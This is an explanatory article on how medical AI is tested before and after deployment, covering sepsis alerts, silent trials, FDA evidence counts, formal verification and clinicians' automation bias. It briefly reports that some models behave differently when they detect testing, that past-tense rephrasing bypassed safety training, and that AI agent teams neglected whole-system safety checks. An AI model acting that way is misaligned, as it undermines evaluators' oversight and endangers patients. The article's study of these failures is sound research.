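# Clinical evaluation of AI systems after deployment, and the harms that earlier testing misses

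## What is tested before deployment and what is studied after it

Clinicians and members of the public now use artificial intelligence (AI) for many medical tasks. Some systems read scans, and others use health records to estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and answer in ordinary language, draft notes, suggest diagnoses and respond to people's questions about their own symptoms. Most AI systems in hospitals provide decision support, meaning that they advise a clinician, who makes the decision.

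Pre-deployment testing is what developers do to check an AI system before anyone relies on it. They may score it on exam questions, run it on stored patient records or simulate its use. Engineers can also prove mathematically that some software meets a written specification, which is called formal verification. Deployment starts when the system is used in the care of real patients, or when people begin to use it for their own health.

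Medical AI mostly affects patients through what people do with its output. Somebody has to notice the output, decide whether to believe it and act differently as a result, and that action then has to help. A correct warning does no good if the nurse has stopped reading warnings, and a wrong reassurance does harm when it leads a doctor to drop a correct suspicion. Testing before deployment covers the output fairly well, but it hardly covers how people respond to it or whether their response helps patients.

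### One sepsis alert, from stored data to the ward

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a delay of hours in treatment can matter. Suppose a hospital builds a sepsis alert. Every hour, the software reads each inpatient's vital signs and blood results, computes a risk score and pages a nurse if the score passes a threshold. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, note that the field has no agreed names for the stages of testing that should follow. The stages below are in the order used in *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), a paper about choosing heart-rhythm drugs. The same order suits most decision support equally well.

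The team first tests the alert on the stored records of 1,000 past patients, 50 of whom developed sepsis. The alert fires for 40 of those 50, a sensitivity of 80%. It also fires for 95 of the 950 patients who never had sepsis, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Even at that seemingly tolerable rate, nurses would receive 135 pages, of which about seven in ten would be false.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the 50 but add false alarms, so developers often quote a figure that doesn't depend on the threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random one who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient who has sepsis with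 one who does not, and the patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

A model can have a respectable AUROC and still have serious faults. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports further checks on seven datasets. On one of them, with 99,492 records from American hospitals, predictions barely changed when the researchers encoded the same clinical facts differently. But the AUROC differed by 0.26 between demographic groups, and shifting the threshold reversed up to 49% of the decisions. The researchers found these problems in stored data, without involving live patients, which is a good argument for using such data to measure more than AUROC.

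External validation repeats the exercise on patients from another hospital or a later year. Here the team finds out whether the model learned something about sepsis or something about the building it was trained in. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for heavy bleeding after childbirth that dropped to an AUROC of 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere, and reached 0.75 only after researchers refitted it to local data. (The sepsis model of the records company Epic did badly at the same step, when many hospitals were already using it.)

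Another weakness of stored records, whatever their source, is that they are already complete when a model is tested on them. A blood result that took four hours to come back may be recorded under the time the blood was drawn, so the model can appear to predict sepsis using information that nurses did not yet have.

Silent mode exposes that sort of problem. The hospital runs the alert on live patients but shows its output to nobody, so the software has to work with whatever data is available at the time. The team can check for missing data and delays, for accuracy in each subgroup, and, as the paper on heart-rhythm drugs adds, for how often the model cannot handle a patient. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants whose AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance. The researchers traced the fall to changes in the mix of ages, the balance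 of left- and right-sided obstruction, and the image format. After they corrected for these, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

Staff do not see the system's output in a silent trial, so the trial cannot show what they would have done with it. Nor do silent trials always establish that the output was right. In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, Tikhomirov and colleagues found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. The overwhelming majority reported AUROC and similar technical figures. Far fewer checked the outputs against what was true of the patients at the site, and the reviewers found relatively little about how people would interact with the system. There is no formal guideline for running a silent trial, which Tikhomirov calls "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer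 AI use in medicine* (2026).

Next, staff on one or two wards see the alert while researchers watch. The researchers note whether the page arrives while the nurse is giving medicines to someone else, and whether the nurse phones a doctor or takes the patient's temperature again and waits. Vasey and colleagues, who developed the DECIDE-AI guideline through a consensus process among 151 experts, compare this stage to the first two phases of drug testing, which look at safety before anyone pays for a large trial. Developers can simulate some of this stage, and several of the experts thought they should do so before clinical use and report it separately. The group concluded that even a thorough simulation will not reveal every problem of live use.

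Staff also come to trust the alert more or less as they see it succeed and fail, and a trial that starts before their trust settles may measure the alert's effect while they are still learning when to rely on it. Early use gives the team time to notice this and redesign the alert between rounds. Making such changes during a later trial could make its results impossible to interpret. Early use involves too few patients and users to show whether the alert reduces deaths.

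Close supervision also limits what a study can show. In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) discuss a feasibility study in which AMIE, a conversational diagnostic system, took histories from 100 urgent-care patients. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, each patient had a single main complaint, and a physician watched every conversation and could stop it. Sivanathan and colleagues consider this design responsible, but it also excluded the patients whom a mistake would hurt most.

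In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign patients or wards to get the alert or go without it, so they can attribute later differences to the alert. Suppose each group has 1,000 high-risk patients, and 200 die without the alert and 160 die with it. The odds of death are 160 to 840 with the alert and 200 to 800 without it, which gives an odds ratio of 0.76. A ratio below 1 means the odds of death are lower with the alert. The risk of death falls from 20% to 16%, a risk ratio of 0.80, and readers often confuse the two ratios.

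If the trial were repeated, chance would change these numbers. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.61 to 0.96, indicates by how much. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 trials. With a tenth as many patients, and 16 deaths against 20, the odds ratio would still be 0.76, but the interval would run from 0.37 to 1.57, which is compatible with both a large benefit and serious harm.

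Now suppose that for 200 of the 1,000 patients in the alert group, the page never reached a nurse because the ward was overwhelmed that night, and that 60 of those 200 died. Among the other 800, 100 died (12.5%). An intention-to-treat analysis counts all patients in the group to which they were randomly assigned, whatever happened next, so it compares a death rate of 16% in the alert group with 20% in the control group. Comparing 12.5% with 20% would be unfair because the control group also includes patients from overwhelmed nights. The hospital also needs the 16% figure because some pages would go unread if it bought the system.

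A trial covers every step from an AI system's alert to its effect on patients only if it measures patient outcomes, such as deaths. *AI as an intervention* (2025) argues that medical AI should be judged by patient outcomes, like any other intervention, and that researchers should have to justify measuring anything else. Even then, the overall results don't show why the alert worked, or whether a small group of patients was harmed although the average outcome was good. The result has also been shown only for the hospitals and software version in the trial.

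After deployment, the hospital keeps monitoring for falling accuracy, unequal performance, safety incidents and changes in practice that alter how useful the alert is. This surveillance can detect harms too rare for any trial to pick up, and it covers patients whom trials exclude. But it lacks a comparison group, so if deaths rise, the cause may be the alert, a bad influenza season or a staff shortage. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of work on this stage, reports repeated calls for clear ownership, feedback channels and rules for retiring models, but little direct evidence of how organisations do any of these things.

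### Laboratory studies and studies in real care

A controlled study compares people who receive an AI system's output with people who receive no output or a different one. Researchers can run it on a hospital ward or with written cases. For example, thirty doctors might read twenty invented patient files, some randomly selected to include a sepsis score. Nobody's treatment depends on the doctors' answers.

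Tests done in a quiet room without real patients leave out much of what makes clinical work hard. *TRIAGE* (2026) lists time pressure, incomplete information and interruptions among the reasons offline tests can overestimate a system's reliability in practice. Doctors in these tests may also be less careful than usual because no patient is at risk, or more careful because researchers are watching.

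Laboratory studies still provide evidence about deployment because they examine what people do with the output, which benchmark scores don't measure. Researchers can also plant a wrong score in a file where they know the right answer and count the doctors who follow it, which no ethics committee would allow on a ward. In real care, wrong advice comes without warning, the right answer may stay unknown, and nobody can treat the same patient once with the alert and once without. A laboratory experiment can therefore show that a kind of error happens and what causes it. A study in real care is needed to measure how often the error happens on a ward and whether a colleague catches it before the patient is harmed.

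### How rarely anyone measures outcomes

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed the public evidence for every AI-enabled device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to prospective trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. Twelve had results posted there, and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three devices (0.2%) had a trial whose main measure was an outcome for patients, a category that covered death, major illness, hospital admission and quality of life. Of the other 31 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patient benefit, and three measured processes such as workflow. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials. Although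 the review describes all 34 trials as prospective, its breakdown of their designs classes four as retrospective.

The law explains much of this. Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) pathway, which requires the manufacturer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A manufacturer who can show this doesn't need to run a new prospective trial.

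The figure of three may be too low because of how the reviewers searched. A program collected trial numbers from the summaries that the FDA publishes for cleared devices, and the reviewers then looked for papers carrying those numbers in PubMed, an index of medical literature. A separate automated search of PubMed paired the names of devices and manufacturers with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". Both searches could miss a trial that the FDA summary doesn't mention. They are most likely to miss trials that began after clearance, which are the most relevant to deployment, because the summary dates from the clearance decision.

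Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge further gaps. They could not read every summary in full, manufacturers keep some studies private, and the search did not systematically cover unregistered work. They also classed each trial by its primary endpoint, so a trial that recorded deaths as a secondary result would not be among the three. They had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the count cannot show that AI is worse than the rest of the industry.

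Other ways of counting give higher figures. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported on an earlier study of 292 devices with validation data, in which 148 had been tested prospectively, 22 of them in randomised trials. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, described a study of 903 devices, 505 of which had a clinical performance study available when they were cleared. So a device with no outcome trial may still have been tested. Some trials also don't appear in FDA documents. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 trials across many countries and specialties, 70 of them with positive primary results. Abulibdeh and colleagues think negative findings are seldom published, so that success rate may be too high.

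The search may have missed some devices with outcome trials, so three is best treated as a minimum. But it would have had to miss about 65 for the true share to reach even 5%.

The FDA's list also leaves out the general-purpose chatbots that people consult about their health. Sivanathan and colleagues cite two large reviews of LLM studies. In the first, 5% of 519 evaluations published up to early 2024 used data from real patient care, and most of the rest tested medical knowledge on curated questions. In the second, 19 of 4,609 studies up to late 2025 were prospective randomised trials with real-world data.

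### The evaluation gap

General-purpose AI has the same problem outside medicine. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with guidance from over 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that a system's test results are a poor guide to how useful or dangerous it will be once people rely on it. The report attributes this gap partly to the tests themselves. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut or because the question was in its training data. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and behave differently when tested.

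Better questions would fix only some of this, because even a sound score may not predict how a model performs with real users. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which developers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. They also cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. Testers also cannot foresee every use. For instance, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to bypass some models' safety training.

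These examples mostly concern what the model produces when real people type to it. Whether anyone acted on an unsafe response and came to harm must be measured separately. The sepsis alert would have the same gap between output and outcome even if its score were exactly as accurate on the ward as on stored data, because a nurse still has to answer the page.

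## How parts that meet their specifications can cause harm together

Formal verification is the most demanding kind of pre-deployment testing. A proof covers every case that a mathematical model allows, not just the cases somebody thought to test. But the model has to include the patient and the device's user, and engineers know much less about them than about their own software. A patient can therefore come to harm even when the proof is correct.

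### What a proof about a medical device covers

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) describe verification as a yes-or-no question with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property that should always hold. A program searches for a sequence of events in which the system breaks the property. If it finds one, the answer is no, and the program outputs that sequence, called a counterexample. If none exists, the answer is yes, and some tools also supply a proof that others can check.

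A property that engineers check usually starts as a sentence in the written specification. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories*, a 2015 paper on checking requirements, includes a rule for a patient-controlled pain pump, which delivers a drug into a vein and gives an extra dose when the patient presses a button. Under this rule, whenever the alarm subsystem has detected a severe hazard, the pump must never infuse faster than the rate that keeps the vein open. Engineers can translate the rule into logic and check it against every state of the software. But the rule applies only once the alarm subsystem has detected a hazard, so it can hold in every state even if the subsystem misses one.

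Specifications can also be wrong. The same check found a subtly incorrect requirement in one of the pump's six components. *Early Validation of High-level Requirements on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports a worse fault in a pain pump, which could overdose a patient in certain situations because a requirement was missing. It is much better to find such faults before a pump reaches a ward, which is why *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025), a project on the T34 syringe driver, argues against relying on incident reports.

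The model of the environment is harder to get right, as the Therac-25 shows. This radiotherapy machine gave several patients fatal overdoses in the 1980s. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) models it as a terminal, a beam and a turntable. Before the machine fires an X-ray beam, the turntable must rotate a component called the flattener into place, or the patient receives a dangerously concentrated dose. The property to verify was that the flattener is in place whenever the machine has just fired an X-ray.

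The researchers modeled the environment as the nurse's expected routine. The nurse types "x" for X-ray or "e" for electron mode, presses enter, waits for the message "beam ready" and presses "b" to fire. The model of the machine has 21 states and the model of the nurse has five, so a computer can easily check every combination. It found no violation, so the Therac-25 was safe by this standard.

The researchers then let the nurse depart from the routine. Suppose the nurse types "e" by mistake, moves back up with the arrow key and changes it to "x". If the nurse presses enter and fires before the turntable stops, the beam reaches the patient unflattened. An older machine, the Therac-20, passed the same standard check and also tolerated this correction, because a hardware interlock held the beam until the flattener was in place. The Therac-25's designers had left out the interlock to save money.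 When Meira-Góes and colleagues changed the terminal software to ignore keystrokes until the turntable stopped, the model tolerated every departure that the Therac-20 tolerated.

They found a similar weakness in a model of a pain pump. The pump was supposed to give no drug after a power failure. The model met this requirement as long as the nurse plugged the pump in, ran the treatment and only then unplugged it, but not when somebody could unplug the pump during treatment.

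When engineers verify hardware, they often model an environment that can do more than the real one could. The equivalent here would be to let the modelled nurse do anything at all. Seshia and colleagues point out that for environments as complicated as city traffic, this approach produces so many spurious failures that the verification is useless. People who share control of a machine are also hard to model in other ways, because their behaviour is so variable. The problem is especially bad for decision support. A radiotherapy machine can refuse a keystroke, but a sepsis alert depends on the nurse's response, and if the modelled nurse may ignore every page, no alert is provably safe.

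### An insulin system with a verified core

None of those devices uses AI. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes one that does. A person with type 1 diabetes has used it for months. People with this disease produce no insulin. GlucOS reads a glucose sensor every five minutes and sets the rate of an insulin pump. Too much insulin can kill within hours, and it cannot be removed from the body.

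A neural network predicts how much insulin the user will need. The team limited what the network could do rather than trying to prove anything about it. A much simpler controller calculates a dose from current readings alone, and the network can deliver at most three hours' worth of background insulin more than this controller would. The researchers tested the limit on 21 simulated patients, using a network sabotaged to give ten times the right dose. The patients spent 78% of their time in the healthy glucose range with the limit and none without it, compared with 88% under the normal network.

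For the proof, the team translated the dosing code into Dafny, a language in which programmers state what must be true before and after each function runs. The sensor's reading differs from the patient's real glucose level, so they added a variable, used only in the proof, to represent the real level. They assumed that the difference stays within the manufacturer's published error bounds for the sensor, and that the phone's operating system, the sensor and the pump hardware work properly. They copied the verified code back into the app by hand. The team found nine bugs. The core algorithms were all correct, and the bugs were in places such as user settings, which interacted with the core in subtle ways.

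The software also relies on a calculation of how the user's glucose should respond to insulin, but the actual response often differs. GlucOS therefore keeps checking, and stops the insulin if glucose is falling at least 30 mg/dl per hour faster than calculated. After two hours, it hands control to the user. In 90 days of one user's data, glucose was falling too fast by this measure 9.0% of the time, or about two hours a day, and the longest episode lasted 65 minutes. The researchers reviewed one week of the data with the user and found that exercise explained all five episodes of half an hour or more.

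So the model of the body was wrong every day, and the system was built to cope with that. Seshia and colleagues recommend this approach of identifying the assumptions that a system's safety depends on and monitoring them while it runs. It suits glucose, which a sensor can measure every five minutes, but no sensor on a ward can detect that a nurse has stopped trusting an alarm.

Real use also exposed a fault that the proof did not cover. GlucOS warns users when their glucose is about to fall too low, and at first these warnings came from a separate app that needed an internet connection. One participant went canoeing, lost the connection and got no warnings, so the team moved the warnings into the main app. The evidence that GlucOS is safe is still thin. Seven people took part, and the system controlled insulin for only one of them. The other six used the warnings for two months, and the share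 of time they spent with low glucose fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, but there was no comparison group.

### The dispute over guarantees

Some researchers want to rely on proof far more than this. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling very capable AI. No machine, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and checking a proof takes little computation. They propose hardware that will not operate without a proof. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not run until it had a proof of safety. Their strongest claim is that physical, digital and even social systems can be modelled precisely enough for such proofs.

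*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more careful guarantee, which holds relative to a "world model", a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The guarantee may be a proof, or only an upper limit on the probability of harm. The world model should cover every effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

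They think testing alone will never justify enough confidence in a system, partly because people adapt. A driverless car may cover a million miles safely, but that record means less if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. The same objection applies to any hospital alert tested on staff who were new to it.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of both proposals, replies that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has a set of symbols that adequately describes a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a person has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect set of rules would need detailed measurements of the particular patient as a starting point. Dickson adds that a proof about a machine's design doesn't establish that the physical machine matches it.

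Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong, but would still keep verification as one method among several. The talk also describes the proposal for DNA machines as about a thousand years ahead of microbiology. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, had already argued that proving what an agent does cannot guarantee what happens next in the physical world.

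Omohundro replies to Dickson that engineers design bridges by following rules that hold within known limits, rather than by simulating every atom, and that a computer could prove that a given design obeys those rules. Omohundro also says that the aim is to build new systems that people can verify, which is much easier than verifying existing ones. The first targets would be software and hardware that attackers cannot break into, and deciding which DNA is harmful could wait. Omohundro accepts that no proof can prevent physical failures, but thinks that engineers can limit how likely these failures are and how much damage they do.

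Much of this reply holds up for devices. GlucOS needed a rough calculation of how glucose responds to insulin, a limit on the sensor's error and a safe way to stop, but no simulation of cells. Dickson's comparison with whole-body simulation therefore overstates what a narrow guarantee requires. AI has also become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check, as Tegmark and Omohundro predicted, so the effort of writing them is a weaker objection than it was.

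Their claim about social systems does not hold, at least for hospitals. Nurses change how they work when they get a new alarm, whereas the strength of steel doesn't change because an engineer has calculated it. To prove that a sepsis alert reduces deaths, someone would need a model of how staff respond to it over months. Omohundro's defence, which is about bridges, code and hardware, doesn't supply one. Under the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, the guarantee holds if the world model is right. But for decision support, that model would have to describe how people respond, and nobody knows that before deployment.

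### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, argues that many accidents in complex systems happen when each part does what its designers intended but the combination is unsafe. Traditional safety engineering looks for the component that broke, and in these accidents none did. On this view, making every part more reliable may not make the system safer. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend her book, *Engineering a Safer World*.

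Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Nurses, doctors, software and managers all act to keep a process within safe limits, each working from some picture of its state, and accidents happen when that picture is wrong. In the Therac-25 case, the screen gave the nurse reason to think the machine was ready, but the turntable was still moving.

Her method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps, which might apply to the sepsis alert from the previous section as follows.

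The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that lead to them, called hazards. Here the loss is a death from sepsis, and the hazard is a patient with sepsis going untreated for several hours. Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who can act on whom and what information comes back. The laboratory sends results to the software, the software pages the nurse, the nurse examines the patient and calls a doctor, and the doctor orders antibiotics. The hospital's managers set the alert's threshold and decide how many nurses are on duty.

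In the third step, the analysts take each action in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA gives them four possibilities to consider:

| How an action can be unsafe | Example from the nurse's work |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when the patient needs it | The nurse does not call the doctor about a patient with sepsis |
| Somebody takes it when it does harm | A call about a well patient draws the only doctor away from a sick one |
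| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse waits for a page before examining a patient who looks ill |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The nurse gives up hourly checks because no page has come |

Finally, the analysts look for reasons each of these might happen. Suppose a blood result takes four hours, which is within the laboratory's target. The software correctly computes a low score from the data it has, so it sends no page. The nurse, who answers every page promptly, assumes from the silence that the patient is stable and postpones a check that would have revealed a fever. Each part has met its specification, but the patient goes untreated. The analysts might then require the software to show when a result is missing, and require the ward to keep up its hourly checks whether or not the software sends a page.

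STPA can do this before anybody has used the alert, and it includes the people whom a proof leaves out. But it depends on the analysts' imagination, and it doesn't give probabilities, so it can identify a nurse's trust in a silent alarm as a hazard without showing how often this happens.

### A nurse and an alarm

Some arithmetic shows how much that trust could matter. Suppose 100 patients deteriorate. A nurse working alone notices 90 of them, and an alarm tested alone catches 80. If the two are independent, the nurse also notices 18 of the 20 patients the alarm misses, so together they catch 98. Safety engineers do the same calculation by multiplying the failure rates, since 10% of 20% is 2%. Dalrymple and colleagues give this rule for backup components whose failures are independent.

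Now suppose the nurse comes to rely on the alarm and looks less closely at patients it hasn't flagged. If the nurse notices only six (30%) of the 20 patients the alarm misses, together they catch 86. Although the alarm works, the hospital now misses 14 patients, up from 10 before it added the alarm. The nurse would have to notice 10 of the 20 (50%) for the hospital to miss no more patients than before.

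The nurse and the alarm might also miss the same patients for other reasons, for example because some patients' vital signs stay normal until very late. But that alone cannot bring the total below 90, because a nurse who works as before still notices the same 90 patients. At worst, the 20 patients the alarm misses include all ten that the nurse would miss. The nurse still notices the other ten, so the total is 90, the same as without the alarm. A total below 90 therefore means that the nurse's behaviour has changed.

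The break-even point depends on how many patients the alarm catches. If it catches only 60, the nurse would have to notice 75% of the patients it misses. If it catches 90 or more, the nurse and alarm together cannot catch fewer than the nurse did alone. All these figures depend on the nurse acting on every correct alarm, which is an optimistic assumption on a ward where most pages are false.

The 30% is invented, but experimenters have measured automation bias, the tendency behind it, in clinicians. Testing the nurse and the alarm separately would not reveal the problem, because the alarm would still catch 80% and the nurse, tested without it, would still notice 90%, at least until long reliance on the alarm eroded that skill. To find the problem, someone would have to count the missed patients on a ward where nurses had used the alarm long enough to trust it. Even that count is difficult,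 because a prediction that prompts treatment can change the outcome it predicted.

### Teams of AI agents

Combined AI components can fail in much the same way. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams built from the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records to work with, and the researchers tested the finished software on another 100, including 28 sepsis cases.

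Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because within that limit they could treat at most 14 of the 100 patients, and so catch at most half of the 28 cases. The experiment therefore measured which goal they would give up.

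The single agent did the whole job. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not talk to one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models from Anthropic. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

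To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had run the complete software on real data, whether any had noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and whether any had tried to fix it. The Mythos Preview teams did each of these less often than a single agent did. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. An agent that keeps to its assigned module is following instructions, which is normally what its developers want. But when all eight programming agents do so, it may be nobody's job to check whether the whole system is safe.

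Across all five models, single agents beat teams by 24 points. The gap fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for differences in testing, noticing and fixing. That is good evidence for their explanation but doesn't settle it, because they randomly assigned only the arrangements and could only observe the behaviour.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code, worked better and raised the teams' average by 26 points. Adding a safety document written by the project manager increased the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the only remedy that worked reliably across models.

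The study is limited because it involved no patients, every model came from one company, and the researchers chose tasks on which earlier work had already found teams to be less safe. Diffusion of responsibility explained much less on another task, in which agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. On that task, teams scored 12 to 17 points worse than single agents with four of the models, but only three points worse with Mythos Preview, which had the widest gap on the sepsis task. A team's result on one task was therefore a poor guide to its safety on the other.

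## Experiments with clinicians who receive AI advice

Many laboratory experiments with clinicians test for automation bias, in which a person either follows automated advice despite evidence against it or misses something because the system did not flag it, as the nurse in the alarm example did. The experiments mostly concern the first form, probably because wrong answers that people copied are easier to count than findings they never looked for.

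### How the experiments work

In a written-case experiment, each case (or vignette) describes a patient's history, examination and test results. The clinician typically lists possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. Doctors who do not know which advice the clinician received then mark the answers. In an image-reading experiment, the clinician judges a photograph, scan or tissue slide.

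Some experiments give clinicians an AI system's unaltered advice, including its mistakes. But a good system makes few mistakes, so a small experiment might include too few to study. Researchers therefore often plant errors so that they can choose how many there are and which cases contain them.

To measure how advice affects clinicians' answers, researchers can randomly assign clinicians to different kinds of advice, or ask each clinician to answer alone first and again after seeing the advice. The before-and-after design needs fewer people and shows which answers changed, but clinicians may change an answer simply because the researchers asked twice.

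In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. The experts performed better overall when they could see the AI's estimates, but in about 7% of cases an expert whose first estimate was right gave a wrong one after inaccurate advice. Earlier studies in other specialties found rates of 6% to 11%. Two estimates made two weeks apart would differ somewhat even without AI, so the advice may not have caused all of these reversals.

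The experts assessed half of the images under time pressure, which did not make the reversals more common but made the resulting errors larger. For estimates like these, researchers can also measure how far a person's estimate moved toward the AI's. An expert who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway, which gives a "weight of advice" of 0.5. Using a related calculation, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

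### Relying on the AI and relying on oneself

A rise in average accuracy can hide new mistakes, because good advice may correct more answers than bad advice spoils. Two fractions separate these effects:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person adopted the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the original answer.

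A clinician who always made the right choice would score 100% on both fractions. One who always copied the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse, so neither fraction means much alone.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 46 physicians working in dermatology. They used CORA, an LLM system that answers questions using passages from guidelines and a textbook, which it cites. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, the physician saw CORA's answer and citations, rated whether each cited passage supported that answer, and could then change their own. The mistakes in the advice were ones CORA had made, not ones the researchers had added.

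Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The clinicians' first answer was wrong in 215 decisions. CORA was right in 171 of those, and the clinicians adopted its answer in 110, so relative AI reliance was 110/171, or 64.3%. Their first answer was right in 521 decisions. CORA was wrong in 48 of those, and they kept their own answer in 31, so relative self-reliance was 31/48, or 64.6%. In the other 17, they dropped a correct answer for wrong advice, which this report calls a harmful reversal. The paper uses that term for all 23 correct answers that the clinicians abandoned, but CORA was right in the remaining six, so wrong advice cannot explain them.

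No group of physicians answered twice without CORA, so some corrections could have come from reconsidering alone. Few seem to have, because in the 44 decisions where the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, no physician found the right answer on the second attempt. Those questions were probably harder, but if reconsidering alone fixed many errors, it should have fixed a few of these.

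An earlier study, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), had very different results. In it, 223 dermatologists each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, before and after seeing an AI's rating. The researchers told them that the AI was about 80% accurate and gave wrong AI ratings for five of the images.

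| | Chanda and colleagues | Küper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong at first, AI right | 171 decisions | 1,384 decisions |
| Person adopted the AI's answer (relative AI reliance) | 110 (64.3%) | 139 (10.0%) |
| Person right at first, AI wrong | 48 decisions | 569 decisions |
| Person kept own answer (relative self-reliance) | 31 (64.6%) | 487 (85.6%) |
| Accuracy before and after advice | 70.8%, then 82.6% | 63.9%, then 64.9% |

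These dermatologists were much better at resisting wrong advice, but mainly because they rejected nearly all of the AI's advice. Copying the AI every time would have made them correct in 79% of cases, but their final answers were correct in 65%. They still gave up a correct answer in 82 of the 569 cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it.

Several differences between the studies might explain the gap. CORA gave citations, while the skin-lesion AI gave only a position on a scale. Küper's team counted any answer near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved partway towards correct advice might not count as having adopted it. More experienced dermatologists also relied on the AI less, and the average participant had 15 years in the specialty. Doctors don't always defer to AI, but nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

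### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Developers often add citations so that users can check an LLM's answer. In the CORA study, physicians' opinion of the citations was closely related to whether they took the advice. When CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%) if they thought at least one citation supported it, and in 17 of 50 (34%) if they thought none did.

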